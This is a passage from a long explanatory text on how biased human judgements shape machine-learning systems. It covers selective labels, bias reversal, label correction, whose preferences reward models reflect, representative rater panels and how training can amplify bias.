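The officer relies on some things that are recorded in the file, such as the person's age and the time and place, and on others that are not, such as the person's behaviour. The analyst who later trains a model sees only the file. It shows whether someone was carrying contraband only if the officer searched them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it is widespread. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a university sees marks only for the students it admits. Welfare offices, including Amsterdam's, which has tried to automate its screening, learn about errors only in the claims they investigate.

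Suppose two groups have the same file data, and in both groups the officer's private estimates are accurate and take the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 equally often. Half the people in each group are therefore carrying contraband. The officer's threshold is 0.5 for one group and 0.3 for the other, so c is 0.5 and τ is 0.2. An analyst could train three models on the results.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 (the mistreated group) |
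|---|---|---|
| Estimates that lead to a search | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Prediction of a model trained on what searches found | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Prediction of a model trained to copy the decision to search | 50% | 75% |
| Prediction of a model that counts everyone unsearched as innocent | 35% | 45% |

The model trained on what searches found has data only on people the officer searched. In the group with the higher threshold, these people have estimates of 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.7. In the other group, the prejudiced searches add people with an estimate of 0.4, which lowers the average to 0.6. The officer searched more innocent people in the mistreated group, so the model learns that its members are less likely to be guilty.

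Rambachan and Roth prove this in general (Theorem 1). Among people with the same recorded features, the predicted probability for the mistreated group falls or stays the same as τ increases, while the prediction for the other group does not change. They call this bias reversal. If the officer in the example lowered the threshold to 0.2 and searched everyone in the mistreated group, the prediction would reach the correct value of 0.5.

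Theorem 2 covers a model trained to predict the officer's decision. The officer searches two of the four kinds of people in one group and three of the four in the other, so the model predicts search rates of 50% and 75%. The model inherits the officer's prejudice, because its prediction for the second group can only rise or stay the same as τ increases.

Theorem 3 covers a model that predicts whether the officer searched someone and found contraband, and so treats everyone unsearched as innocent. According to Rambachan and Roth, some medical applications fill in missing results this way. The label is now 1 only for successful searches, which make up (0.6 + 0.8)/4 = 35% of one group and (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8)/4 = 45% of the other. The second group looks guiltier only because the officer searched more of its members, so this model also inherits the prejudice.

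The reversed model is still inaccurate because officers mostly search people who look suspicious. It predicts 0.7 and 0.6 when the true rate in both groups is 0.5. If the police searched everyone with a prediction above 0.5, they would search everyone in both groups. The lower prediction helps the mistreated group only when the police rank people and search from the top, or set a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7.

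### From searches to hiring

Prejudiced officers search more people from the group they dislike, whereas prejudiced employers hire fewer, but the reversal occurs in both settings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a manager estimates applicants' chances of doing well at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in both groups, and requires 0.5 from one group and 0.7 from the other. The people hired from the favoured group average 0.7, while those hired from the other group are all at 0.8, so a model trained on the performance of past hires will rate the disfavoured group more highly. A model trained to copy the manager would hire 50% of the favoured group and 25% of the other.

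In the same way, a model can hurt a group that an organisation has tried to help. If a university lowers its entry standard for applicants from one group, those it admits will have weaker results on average, other things being equal, and a model trained on those results will give lower scores to later applicants from that group.

St George's could in principle have trained a program to predict its students' medical exam results. Minority students who got past the panel despite a 15-point penalty would have been strong in other ways, so such a program might have favoured applicants like them. But many minority students had entered through clearing on their grades, and the theory does not apply neatly when students are selected in two different ways.

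Preference learning falls under Theorem 2, because its label is the judge's choice. When people choose which of two patients should get a kidney, or a rater picks the better of two chatbot answers, no later result can show whether the choice was right, as a search shows whether someone was carrying contraband. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring systems often use the human decision as the label too. Bias reversal is therefore no reason to worry less about a system that learns only from judgements.

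An organisation can sometimes train the system to predict a different label. A company with performance data on its staff could predict performance instead of copying its recruiters' decisions. This helps only if the data are sound, and a supervisor's rating is also a judgement, which may carry the same prejudice as the recruiter's.

### What the reversal needs

The reversal depends on prejudice affecting who enters the data but not what is recorded about them. If officers plant evidence on people from one group, or ignore what they find on people from another, the recorded search results are wrong and Theorem 1 no longer holds. Rambachan and Roth assume that this does not happen. Such errors are a form of label bias, in which the gap between the recorded label and the truth differs between groups.

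The officer must also know something useful that is missing from the file. If officers relied only on recorded features, they would search either everyone with a given set of features or no one. The people searched would then be typical of everyone with those features, and the size of τ would not affect the prediction.

The prejudice must also take the form of a different threshold, which economists call taste-based discrimination. The model covers dislike of a group as well as some mistaken beliefs about it. Rambachan and Roth warn that other kinds of discrimination may lead to different conclusions, for example if officers rely on stereotypes or judge one group's behaviour less accurately than another's. The result still holds if the officer's estimates contain random errors, provided the errors are unrelated to the person's guilt and private characteristics and their distribution meets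 a technical condition.

Finally, the model must be able to tell the groups apart, either because race is in the data or because other features reveal it. Otherwise the benefit can go to the wrong people. Suppose nearly all white pedestrians have some recorded feature and nearly all black pedestrians lack it. If the extra searches fall on the few black pedestrians who have it, those found innocent will lower the prediction for everyone with the feature, most of whom are white. Rambachan and Roth conclude that letting a model use race can sometimes reduce racial discrimination.

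They tested the theory on records of New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than four million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only the searches and estimated each person's probability of carrying contraband from the officer's stated reason for the stop and details such as age and location. They then treated people with low estimates as if they had not been searched, using different cut-offs for black and white pedestrians to create different amounts of prejudice. At every level of prejudice, half of the people counted as searched, and the share of them who were black ranged from 80% to 95%.

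New models, trained without the officers' stated reasons, gave the results the theorems predict. As the simulated prejudice grew, the model trained on the results of searches placed fewer black pedestrians in the riskier half, while the models trained on the decision to search, or on whether officers both searched and found contraband, placed more there. The simulation shows that the effect can appear with real people's features and limited data, but not that New York's officers were prejudiced in this way, because the researchers created the prejudice themselves.

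### Choices made in a hurry

The theory treats τ as a fixed fact about the officer, but the prejudice in people's choices can depend on the conditions in which they choose. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether hurried choices produce more biased systems. They recruited 981 people online and showed them film recommendations from strangers, three at a time. Participants had to pick four films and would receive a link to watch one of them. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly assigned them names that suggested the recommender's race and sex.

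The experiment put some participants under time pressure. They were told that they had five minutes, which was not much time, and watched a timer counting down in milliseconds. Others were told that they had 15 minutes, which was plenty, and saw a timer that counted in minutes.

People in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender appeared to belong to their own group. When people were not in a hurry, the difference was 1.4 points, which was only weakly distinguishable from chance. For comparison, participants chose 17.8% of the films recommended by people outside their group.

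The researchers then trained one model on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same people, whose choices were not in either model's training data. The model trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher on average than the rest, and the other model ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. It found no statistically significant preference for the participants' own group in either condition, so it did not confirm that hurrying makes people's choices more biased. The models trained on these choices still ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 places after hurried choices and 1.9 after unhurried ones. Averaging over many similar choices can bring out a slight pattern that individual variation hides. A small difference in predicted choices can also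 move a film several places in a ranking. Training can enlarge a bias in other ways too, for instance when labels are noisy.

### Two Facebook audits

Agan and colleagues next looked for the same pattern on Facebook, where News Feed orders posts from friends and People You May Know suggests new friends. They expected people to scroll past posts with little thought and to take more care over whom to befriend. In a survey of 300 American users, people reported more deliberation about friend suggestions on all nine measures.

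For the American audit, 662 users shared their screens over a video call while a researcher recorded the first 60 posts in their News Feed and the apparent race of each person who posted. The users rated each post from 1 to 7 for how much they wanted to see it. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about race, and when they asked 50 of the users to guess its purpose, none mentioned race.

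On average, News Feed placed posts from people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than posts from other people that the user wanted to see equally. Users gave similar ratings to posts from the two groups. The audit of friend suggestions, with 436 users, found no bias, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out an advantage of more than about 0.19 places.

The researchers repeated the audits with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims instead of racial groups. News Feed ranked posts from the user's own religious group 1.11 places higher. Friend suggestions again showed no detectable bias, but the sample was smaller, and the researchers could not rule out an advantage of up to about 0.84 places.

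For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race wrote 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that News Feed showed and 59.9% of the ten they had reacted to. So users were choosing from a list that already favoured their own race, and their choices favoured it further. Any system that learned from those reactions would pick up a preference that users had not expressed when asked.

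The audits are weaker evidence about the effect of haste than the laboratory experiment, because News Feed and friend suggestions differ in many other ways and outsiders cannot see how either works. The researchers also controlled for how much users wanted to see each post, whereas for friend suggestions they controlled for how familiar the person was. The audits do establish that News Feed ranked posts from other groups lower than users' ratings would justify. Haste is a plausible cause and is consistent with the findings in two countries, but nobody has isolated its effect on Facebook.

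### What people choose and what they endorse

Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, two of the researchers behind the audits, helped develop the general argument in *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023). Developers often want a system to learn what people value or what experts know, but the data contain only what people did. Inferring the judgement behind behaviour requires some account of how the two differ. Collecting more data improves predictions of behaviour but does not provide that account.

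Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to radiologists. Systems that read X-rays usually learn from doctors' diagnoses, and studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A model trained on those diagnoses will learn from tired doctors as well as rested ones. The obvious correction requires data on how long each doctor had been working, which developers typically do not record. Doctors may also miss more in some patients than in others. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians more often failed to recognise physical problems in the knees of black patients and patients on low incomes.

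A developer can sometimes estimate the gap between what people click on and what they want to see by asking them directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users in a small survey want to see posts from two groups equally, but they click on 12% of posts from one group and 10% from the other. The platform could add two percentage points to its predicted click rate for similar posts from the second group. Agan and colleagues propose a correction of this kind and point out that the platform need not survey every user, because the model can learn which sorts of posts people click on more, or less, than they would like. A platform without a survey could compare quick actions, such as pausing over a post, with slower ones, such as writing a comment.

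An admissions office could do something similar by asking its assessors to reread a sample of old applications without time pressure and explain their decisions. If they reversed many of the original rejections of women, the office would have evidence that its records did not match its assessors' considered views.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that quick responses can be as good as or better than deliberate ones when people have had a lot of practice in a predictable setting. An experienced nurse's first impression of a patient may be more useful than the explanation the nurse gives afterwards.

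People can also be prejudiced after careful thought. Collier recalls that after the program came to light, colleagues at St George's told him the school now risked being overrun by poor-quality students from ethnic minorities. Giving those colleagues more time with each application would probably not have changed their scores. Comparing hurried and considered choices can reveal prejudices that people would disown, but it treats the considered choices as correct.

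### Correcting biased labels

If an organisation knows roughly how its records are biased, it may still be able to learn a fair rule from them. Blum and Stangl (2020) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain conditions, adding a fairness requirement to training recovers the most accurate rule even when the labels for one group are badly wrong. Such requirements usually reduce accuracy on the training data, but if those data are biased, a model that fits them less closely may be more accurate in reality.

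The proof concerns two groups, a larger group A with accurate labels and a smaller group B with biased ones. In one version, some of the good candidates from B are missing from the data. In another, the labellers marked each good candidate from B as bad with a fixed probability, ν. The proof also covers both biases together.

In an invented case, 600 applicants come from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group have a strong file and half a weak one. Of the applicants with strong files, 80% are truly good candidates, compared with 20% of those with weak files. The best rule therefore accepts the strong files and rejects the weak ones. The panel judged group A correctly but marked half of the good candidates from group B as bad, so ν is 0.5.

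Of the 100 strong files in group B, 80 belong to good candidates, but the panel labelled only 40 of those 80 "good". It labelled the other 60 files "bad". A model trained to make as few errors as possible against these labels will reject the strong files from group B along with the weak ones.

Blum and Stangl add a requirement called equal opportunity. Among candidates whose recorded label is good, the model must accept the same share from each group.

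| Rule | Errors by the recorded labels | True errors | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong files from both groups | 190 | 160 | Yes |
| Accept strong files from A and no one from B | 170 | 220 | No |
| Accept no one | 350 | 400 | Yes |
| Accept everyone | 450 | 400 | Yes |

Without the requirement, the model rejects everyone from group B, because that rule makes the fewest apparent errors. The requirement excludes that rule, which accepts 80% of the recorded good candidates from A and none from B. Under the requirement, the model could reject everyone from B only if it also rejected everyone from A, which would add 180 errors in the larger group. The best remaining rule is to accept the strong files from both groups, which also makes the fewest true errors.

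That rule meets the requirement despite the wrong labels because the panel's mistakes were spread evenly. With correct labels, the rule accepts 80 of the 100 good candidates in group B. The panel mislabelled half of those with strong files and half of those with weak ones, so the rule now accepts 40 of the 50 recorded good candidates, which is still 80%. Blum and Stangl prove that no other rule meeting the requirement makes fewer apparent errors, as long as group B is small enough and the files are informative enough. For example, if B makes up no more than a quarter of the data, the result holds when the best rule is wrong about less than a third of people.

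Other corrections work in fewer situations. In the invented case, counting each recorded good candidate from group B three times would also solve the problem. The 40 good labels among the strong files would count as 120 and outweigh the 60 bad ones, while the 10 good labels among the weak files would count as 30 against 90. This reweighting can fail if bad candidates are also missing from the data, because the overall proportions may then look right even though the labels are wrong. Adding a second requirement, that the model also accept the same share of recorded bad candidates from each group, makes the result worse. Many good candidates among B's strong files are labelled as bad, so the best rule breaks this requirement and the model has to use a worse one.

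The proof assumes that good candidates are equally common in both groups, that the best rule is equally accurate for each, and that its errors are spread evenly. It also assumes unlimited data and a model that can tell which group people belong to. Blum and Stangl accept that equal proportions of good candidates may be unrealistic in some settings, but think the assumption is reasonable in others, such as offences that two groups commit at similar rates but for which the police arrest one group far more often. Nobody can tell from the records alone whether the proportions are equal, because a shortage of good labels in one group could come from prejudice or from a real difference.

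St George's would have broken another of the proof's assumptions, that mistakes fall on good candidates at random, whether their files are strong or weak. A 15-point penalty leaves an outstanding applicant well inside the interview list but pushes a borderline one off it, so the wrong labels cluster among people near the cut-off. The best rule might then fail the equal opportunity test on the recorded labels, and training would no longer be guaranteed to recover it. The school would also have needed to know each applicant's group, which its forms did not record.

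## Whose judgements are collected and how they are combined

A group can lose out under a learned rule even if every judge is careful and unprejudiced. Its members may be missing from the pool of judges, so the data barely reflect their views. Even if they take part in proportion to their numbers, a larger group may outvote them when the system averages all the answers. Recruiting more judges can fix an unbalanced pool, but it does not help a group that is also a minority in the population.

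### Seventy tenants against thirty

A hypothetical housing office has one repair crew. A boiler and a lift break down on the same day, so the office asks 100 tenants which to repair first. The 70 who can manage the stairs would choose the boiler. The other 30 cannot use stairs and strongly prefer the lift.

The Bradley–Terry model gives the boiler a score of 1 and the lift a score of 30/70, or about 0.43. If the office ranks jobs by score, the crew goes to the boiler every time. The scores reflect only how many tenants chose each repair, so it makes no difference how strongly the 30 who chose the lift feel.

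The office could instead draw one tenant at random for each decision and follow that tenant's preference. The lift would then come first about 30% of the time. The office could also protect whichever group does worse. To do this, it would ask tenants to rate from 0 to 10 how well each policy would serve them. Suppose the 70 tenants give 8 to repairing boilers first and 6 to repairing lifts first, while the 30 give 2 and 10.

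| Rule | How often the boiler comes first | Average rating from the 70 | Average rating from the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by a single Bradley–Terry score | Always | 8 | 2 |
| Follow a randomly drawn tenant | 70% of the time | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Pick the policy that is better for its worse-off group | Never | 6 | 10 |

Under the last rule, lifts are repaired first, because always doing so leaves neither group below 6, while always repairing boilers first leaves one group at 2. This rule requires comparing different people's ratings, and the office cannot work out how those ratings compare from people's choices alone.

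Now suppose only 5 of the 100 tenants who answer cannot use stairs. Under the random draw, the lift's share falls from 30% to 5%. Under the single score, the ranking stays the same, because the minority's preference already lost every time. A better sample would change that ranking only if most tenants in the building preferred the lift.

### Who decides what is toxic

Early research on online comments showed that it matters who the labellers are. Websites trained filters on comments that paid labellers had marked as toxic or acceptable, and researchers found that labellers' identities and political views affected which comments they marked as toxic. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes toxic and biased language as subjective harms and adds that the people most exposed to a harm are well placed to recognise it.

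*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that training chatbots on raters' preferences can produce bias if the pool of raters over-represents some demographic groups. Few datasets record who the raters were. One that does is PRISM, for which about 1,500 people around the world talked with chatbots and scored their answers. It includes the conversations, the scores and details such as each person's age, religion and ethnicity.

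*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses PRISM to show that groups want different things from a chatbot. Black participants, for example, gave more weight to creativity and personalisation than others did. The importance of safety was among the points on which groups differed most. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models are on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American Language.

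### Whose opinions reward models match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven openly available reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. For each question, Elle recorded the model's score for every possible answer and converted the scores into percentages, as if they described a population of respondents. The next step was to compare these percentages with the real answers of 60 groups:

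match = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

The distance is how far, on average, one set of answers would have to move along the scale to become the other. Suppose a question has four ordered options, everyone in a group picks the first, and the model's scores imply an even split between the first and second. Half of the answers would have to move one step, so the distance is 0.5 and the match is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83.

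The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low. The ranking was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was 0.91 among income groups but only 0.3 among ethnic groups, so the results do not support a general claim about which ethnic group reward models favour.

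The choice of model mattered more than the choice of group. In a similar test on PRISM, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. Converting scores into percentages may also explain part of the pattern, because a model that gives every answer nearly the same score will appear to have evenly divided opinions and will match any group whose members disagree a lot with each other.

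The results also do not show that raters caused the mismatch. A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some biases to that earlier stage. Elle could not correct the mismatch by telling the models which group to answer for. Three wordings of the instruction had little effect, and most models matched the intended group better without it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

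### How often reward models agree with each group

Li and colleagues compared reward models with people's choices instead of their survey opinions. They took pairs of chatbot answers that PRISM participants had scored and checked whether each of nine reward models ranked the answers in the same order as the participant. A group's agreement rate is the share of its members' pairs on which the model's ranking matched theirs. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, in percentage points.

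| Attribute | Smallest gap in any model | Largest gap in any model | Models with a statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 4 of 9 |

The differences by religion, ethnicity and location are hard to dismiss as chance, but the sizes of the gaps are not directly comparable. Religion has many more categories than gender, and when there are many small groups, the gap between the highest and lowest tends to be large even if the groups do not really differ. This may be why English proficiency has the second-largest gaps but a significant difference in fewer than half of the models.

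A low agreement rate is also ambiguous. The reward model may have learned other people's preferences, or the group's own scores may be less consistent, in which case no model could predict them well. Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps reflect where companies recruit their labellers, which is plausible, but they had no records of who labelled the training data.

Another test used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would. The reward model scored the non-religious answers −6.33 on average and the Buddhist and folk-religion answers about −7.23. Because the answers were GPT-4o's imitations, the result does not show how the reward model would score what Buddhists actually write.

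### A benchmark built from academic fields

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, point out that different groups often ask a chatbot different questions, so comparing answers to identical questions can miss unfairness. They used eight academic fields as their groups, including physics, economics and computer science, and collected 2,000 abstracts from each. Eight reward models then scored every abstract as the answer to a request to write one for the paper's title. Since experts wrote all the abstracts, Song and colleagues assume that the abstracts are equally good and that a fair model should give every field the same average score.

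In every reward model, at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of fields had significantly different average scores. Song and colleagues conclude that the best reward models are the fairest, because the two ranked highest on a general leaderboard had the smallest gaps between fields, at 12% and 10% of their average score. The gaps in the other models ranged from 40% to 263%.

This conclusion is weak, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. If two fields average 1 and 3, the gap is 100% of the overall average of 2. Adding 10 to every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but the same gap is then only 17% of the overall average. Another of the study's measures compares the differences between fields with the variation within them, and by that measure the top model on the leaderboard was the second worst of the eight.

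It is also unclear whether the gaps would harm anyone. Training compares a chatbot's answers to the same request, so if a reward model scored every economics abstract two points lower, the best one would still rank first among them. Academic fields are also not protected groups, so the benchmark is better evidence that average scores vary by subject than that reward models discriminate.

### Drawing a representative panel

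Citizens' assemblies choose their members by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the assembly resemble the population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used sortition to draw a panel of 145 from PRISM's 1,394 raters, matched to American adults on seven attributes, including age, gender, ethnicity and religion. They trained one copy of a Llama language model on the panel's choices and another on all the raters' choices.

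GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles that a sample of Americans had chosen. The model trained on the panel's judgements ranked above the model trained on everyone's 61.8% of the time, even though it learned from 5,737 comparisons instead of 57,750. A third model learned from all the data, but with each rater weighted by their chance of selection for the panel. It beat the model that weighted everyone equally only 52% of the time.

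The experiment suggests that a small balanced panel can be more useful than a large unbalanced one. But it used only one panel, so some of the gain may come from the particular people selected. Only 56 of the 145 participants took part from the United States, and Sana and colleagues did not test the models for social bias.

Quotas can also leave gaps because they apply to one attribute at a time. A panel can have the right share of women and the right share of black people but hardly any black women. Even on a representative panel, a group that makes up 10% of the population has 10% of the votes and can be outvoted every time.

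### Sampling from the range of preferences

The first kidney study, led by Rachel Freedman, produced a single set of scores that always ranked a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank above one who drank heavily, although some participants had chosen the heavy drinker. To give outvoted participants some influence, Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same survey answers to estimate a range of preferences instead.

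Each preference in the range consists of three weights, for being young, drinking rarely and having no cancer. When a patient and donor join the exchange, the program draws a set of weights and uses it to score everyone who could receive that donor's kidney. It is more likely to draw weights that fit more participants. As before, the program uses the scores only to choose between plans that help the same number of patients.

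Freedman simulated five years of matching 50 times with each program. To measure how well a program satisfied people's preferences, she ranked the patient profiles by the weights drawn for each donation and recorded the recipient's rank, from 1 (most favoured) to 8 (least favoured). The median rank across runs was 3.24 with sampling, 3.66 with a single set of scores and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. All three programs matched about 62% of patients.

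Sampling did better partly because it tries to satisfy the same weights used to measure its success. The outcomes for each patient profile are more informative. Under the single scores, patients with the most popular profile almost always received a kidney. Under sampling, every profile's chances fell between its chances under the single scores and its chances under equal treatment.

Luck, however, plays a larger part with sampling. Two identical patients can get different results because the program drew different weights, which may be hard to explain to the one who loses. Sampling also gives prejudiced judges a share of the decisions. Suppose 90% of judges always choose the sicker patient, while 10% always choose against a patient from a certain religion. If the sicker patient belongs to that religion, a single score still puts them first, but sampling puts them last one time in ten. An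 organisation that wants to sample should therefore first remove attributes that nobody is allowed to take into account.

### Separate models and the worst-off group

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can fit a separate reward model for each group. This lets a chatbot give different users different answers. But in a kidney exchange, each kidney can go to only one patient, so someone still has to decide how to combine the groups' scores.

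MaxMin-RLHF, a method for training chatbots, combines different groups' judgements by raising the score of whichever group the chatbot currently serves worst. In the housing example, this kind of rule raises the 30 tenants' scores from 2 to 10 and lowers the other 70 people's scores by two points each. It lets a small group with strong preferences override a large one, which some people will consider fair and others will not. Since reward models have no natural zero, the developer also has to put the groups' scores on a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine which group counts as worst off. Song and colleagues object that methods of this kind assume all groups ask the same questions.

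Training a separate model for each group requires enough data from every group, which is hardest to get for the smallest ones. It also requires raters to disclose their religion or ethnicity. Each model averages away disagreements within its group, so a Muslim rater whose views differ from those of most Muslim raters is still outvoted.

Li and colleagues tried to repair a single reward model instead. They trained it to give equal scores to answers written from the viewpoints of different groups, while limiting how far it could move from its original settings. In a model based on Llama, the average agreement gap fell from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points. The model's score on a test of ordinary chat also fell, from 91.6 to 81.8, and its reasoning score fell from 94.5 to 86.1. A reward model could meet the equality requirement perfectly by giving every answer the same score, which would make it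 useless, so such losses are not surprising.

### When the public writes the principles

A public vote does not always produce a more biased system. The best-known example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. It trains its models partly with a constitution, a written list of principles that a model applies when it chooses between two answers. Huang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on each other's. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but had no quota for race because the survey company's tools did not track it.

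Picking the principles with the most votes would have let a majority outvote everyone else. The researchers instead divided participants into two groups according to how they voted, and calculated

consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

Suppose group 1 is twice as large as group 2. A principle with 90% support in group 1 and 30% in group 2 has 70% support overall, as does a principle with 70% support in both. The first gets a consensus score of 0.27 and the second 0.49. The study's cut-off was 0.723, roughly the score of a principle with 85% support in each group.

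*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority that votes as a bloc, so the objection applies mainly to people who are too few or too scattered to form one of the two groups. Disabled people could easily be in that position. They did not lose out in this case, because the public's list includes making answers accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own list does not specifically address.

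The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. They tested both on BBQ, a set of questions used to check whether a model relies on stereotypes when it has too little information to answer. The model trained on the public's constitution had lower bias scores on all nine dimensions, which include race, religion, gender and disability, with the largest improvement on disability. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, and raters found them similarly helpful.

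The models differed only in their constitutions, so the principles probably caused the improvement. But the experiment compared only two lists of principles, and the researchers took steps to keep prejudice out of the public's list. They removed hateful and offensive proposals before the vote, and one of the examples they gave participants was that the AI should not say racist or sexist things. Participants also wrote general principles instead of choosing between people. This may matter because visitors to the Moral Machine were more egalitarian when they set a general rule on social status than when they decided whom to save. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the same 1,002 people rated answers or ranked patients.

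Although the model was less biased, its answers to opinion surveys were two to three percentage points further from those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. They did not directly measure whether it followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any specific principle.

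A more recent project, *Beyond Preferences*, had mixed results. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) built one constitution from raters' choices alone and another from raters' written reasons and PRISM participants' statements of how AI should behave. A language model condensed the statements into principles, which risks losing minority positions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries of public opinion tend to leave such positions out. When 51 people compared the two constitutions as a way to govern AI in the United States, 40 preferred the one that included the public's statements.

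Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each constitution. The two had almost the same bias scores on BBQ, 0.063 for the model with the public's statements and 0.061 for the other. Both gave the correct answer, "cannot tell", to only about 8% of the questions that lacked the necessary information. The researchers also gave each model 100 requests designed to provoke harmful answers and classified the replies themselves. They found no discriminatory content in the replies from the model with the public's statements, but found it in 6% of the other model's replies.

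A constitution can change how a model responds to provocation without changing its score on a stereotype test. The difference probably arises because people mention different things when asked in different ways. Fairness came up in 11.5% of the PRISM statements but in 0.7% of the reasons raters gave for preferring one answer to another. Most everyday requests do not raise fairness, so a developer who relies only on comparisons of ordinary answers will rarely learn that people care about it.

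## How training can enlarge a bias

A system that copies its judges can end up more biased than they are. If the judges' answers are inconsistent, a model may match them best by giving the most common answer every time. If developers use a slightly biased score to train another system, that system may learn to produce little except what the score favours.

### Training on inconsistent answers

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used a task with known right answers. They showed each of 50 people 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, half of them more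 sad. The network answered "more sad" for 65% of the new sets.

The network could do the task well, getting 96% of new sets right when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. They also trained it on two artificial sets of labels, both with the same slight tilt as the participants' answers. The tilt is the number of percentage points by which the share of "more sad" answers exceeds 50%.

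| Training labels | Share of labels that were correct | Tilt in the labels | Tilt in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight tilt | 50% | 3 | 50 |

With random labels, nothing about the faces helps to predict the answer. If 53% of the labels are "more sad", a network that chose "more sad" at random 53% of the time would match the labels only about half the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). One that always chose "more sad" would match them 53% of the time. Training favours the better match, so the network gave the majority answer for every set.

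The participants' answers were less noisy than that, because some sets of faces are easy to judge and others are nearly balanced. In an invented example, judges label 100 sets, half of them truly sad. They label every clear set correctly but lean towards "more sad" on the borderline sets, which the model cannot tell apart.

| Borderline sets | "More sad" labels from the judges | "More sad" answers from the model |
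|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 clear + 13 borderline = 53 | 40 clear + 20 borderline = 60 |
| 50 | 25 clear + 28 borderline = 53 | 25 clear + 50 borderline = 75 |
| 100 | 53 borderline | 100 borderline |

The same thing can happen to a priority rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that caseworkers mark 52% of one group's files as urgent and 48% of another's, and nothing else in the files helps to predict their decisions. A model that has to answer yes or no will mark everyone in the first group as urgent and no one in the second. A model that reports probabilities will give 52% and 48%, which preserves the original gap. But if an office ranks people by those probabilities, everyone in the first group will come ahead of everyone in the second, just as a slight difference decided ties in the kidney exchange.

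Asking several caseworkers about each file and recording the majority view would not help if they all lean the same way, because the majority vote would exaggerate the lean before training began. More careful judgements would help, and so would files that contain more of what the caseworkers know. Collecting more files of the same kind is less reliable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites research in which the enlargement of the bias varied with the model's capacity, the length of training and the amount of data, and did not shrink steadily as the data grew.

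### What people learn from the model

Glickman and Sharot next tested whether the network's bias would spread to people. Fifty new participants first judged 150 sets of faces without the network. They then judged 300 more, and for each set they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could then change their own.

Working alone, participants said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. When they worked with the network, an average of 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad", rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for the same face, so they had learned to see faces more as the network did, rather than copying it.

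Exchanges between people alone had no such effect. People who studied the original participants' answers and then judged new faces said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the original 53%. Another group averaged 51.5% when they saw those people's answers and 50.6% when they worked alone.

Some of the difference came from what participants believed about their partner. Glickman and Sharot ran two further versions of the experiment, one presenting the network's answers as another person's and the other presenting a person's answers as an AI's.

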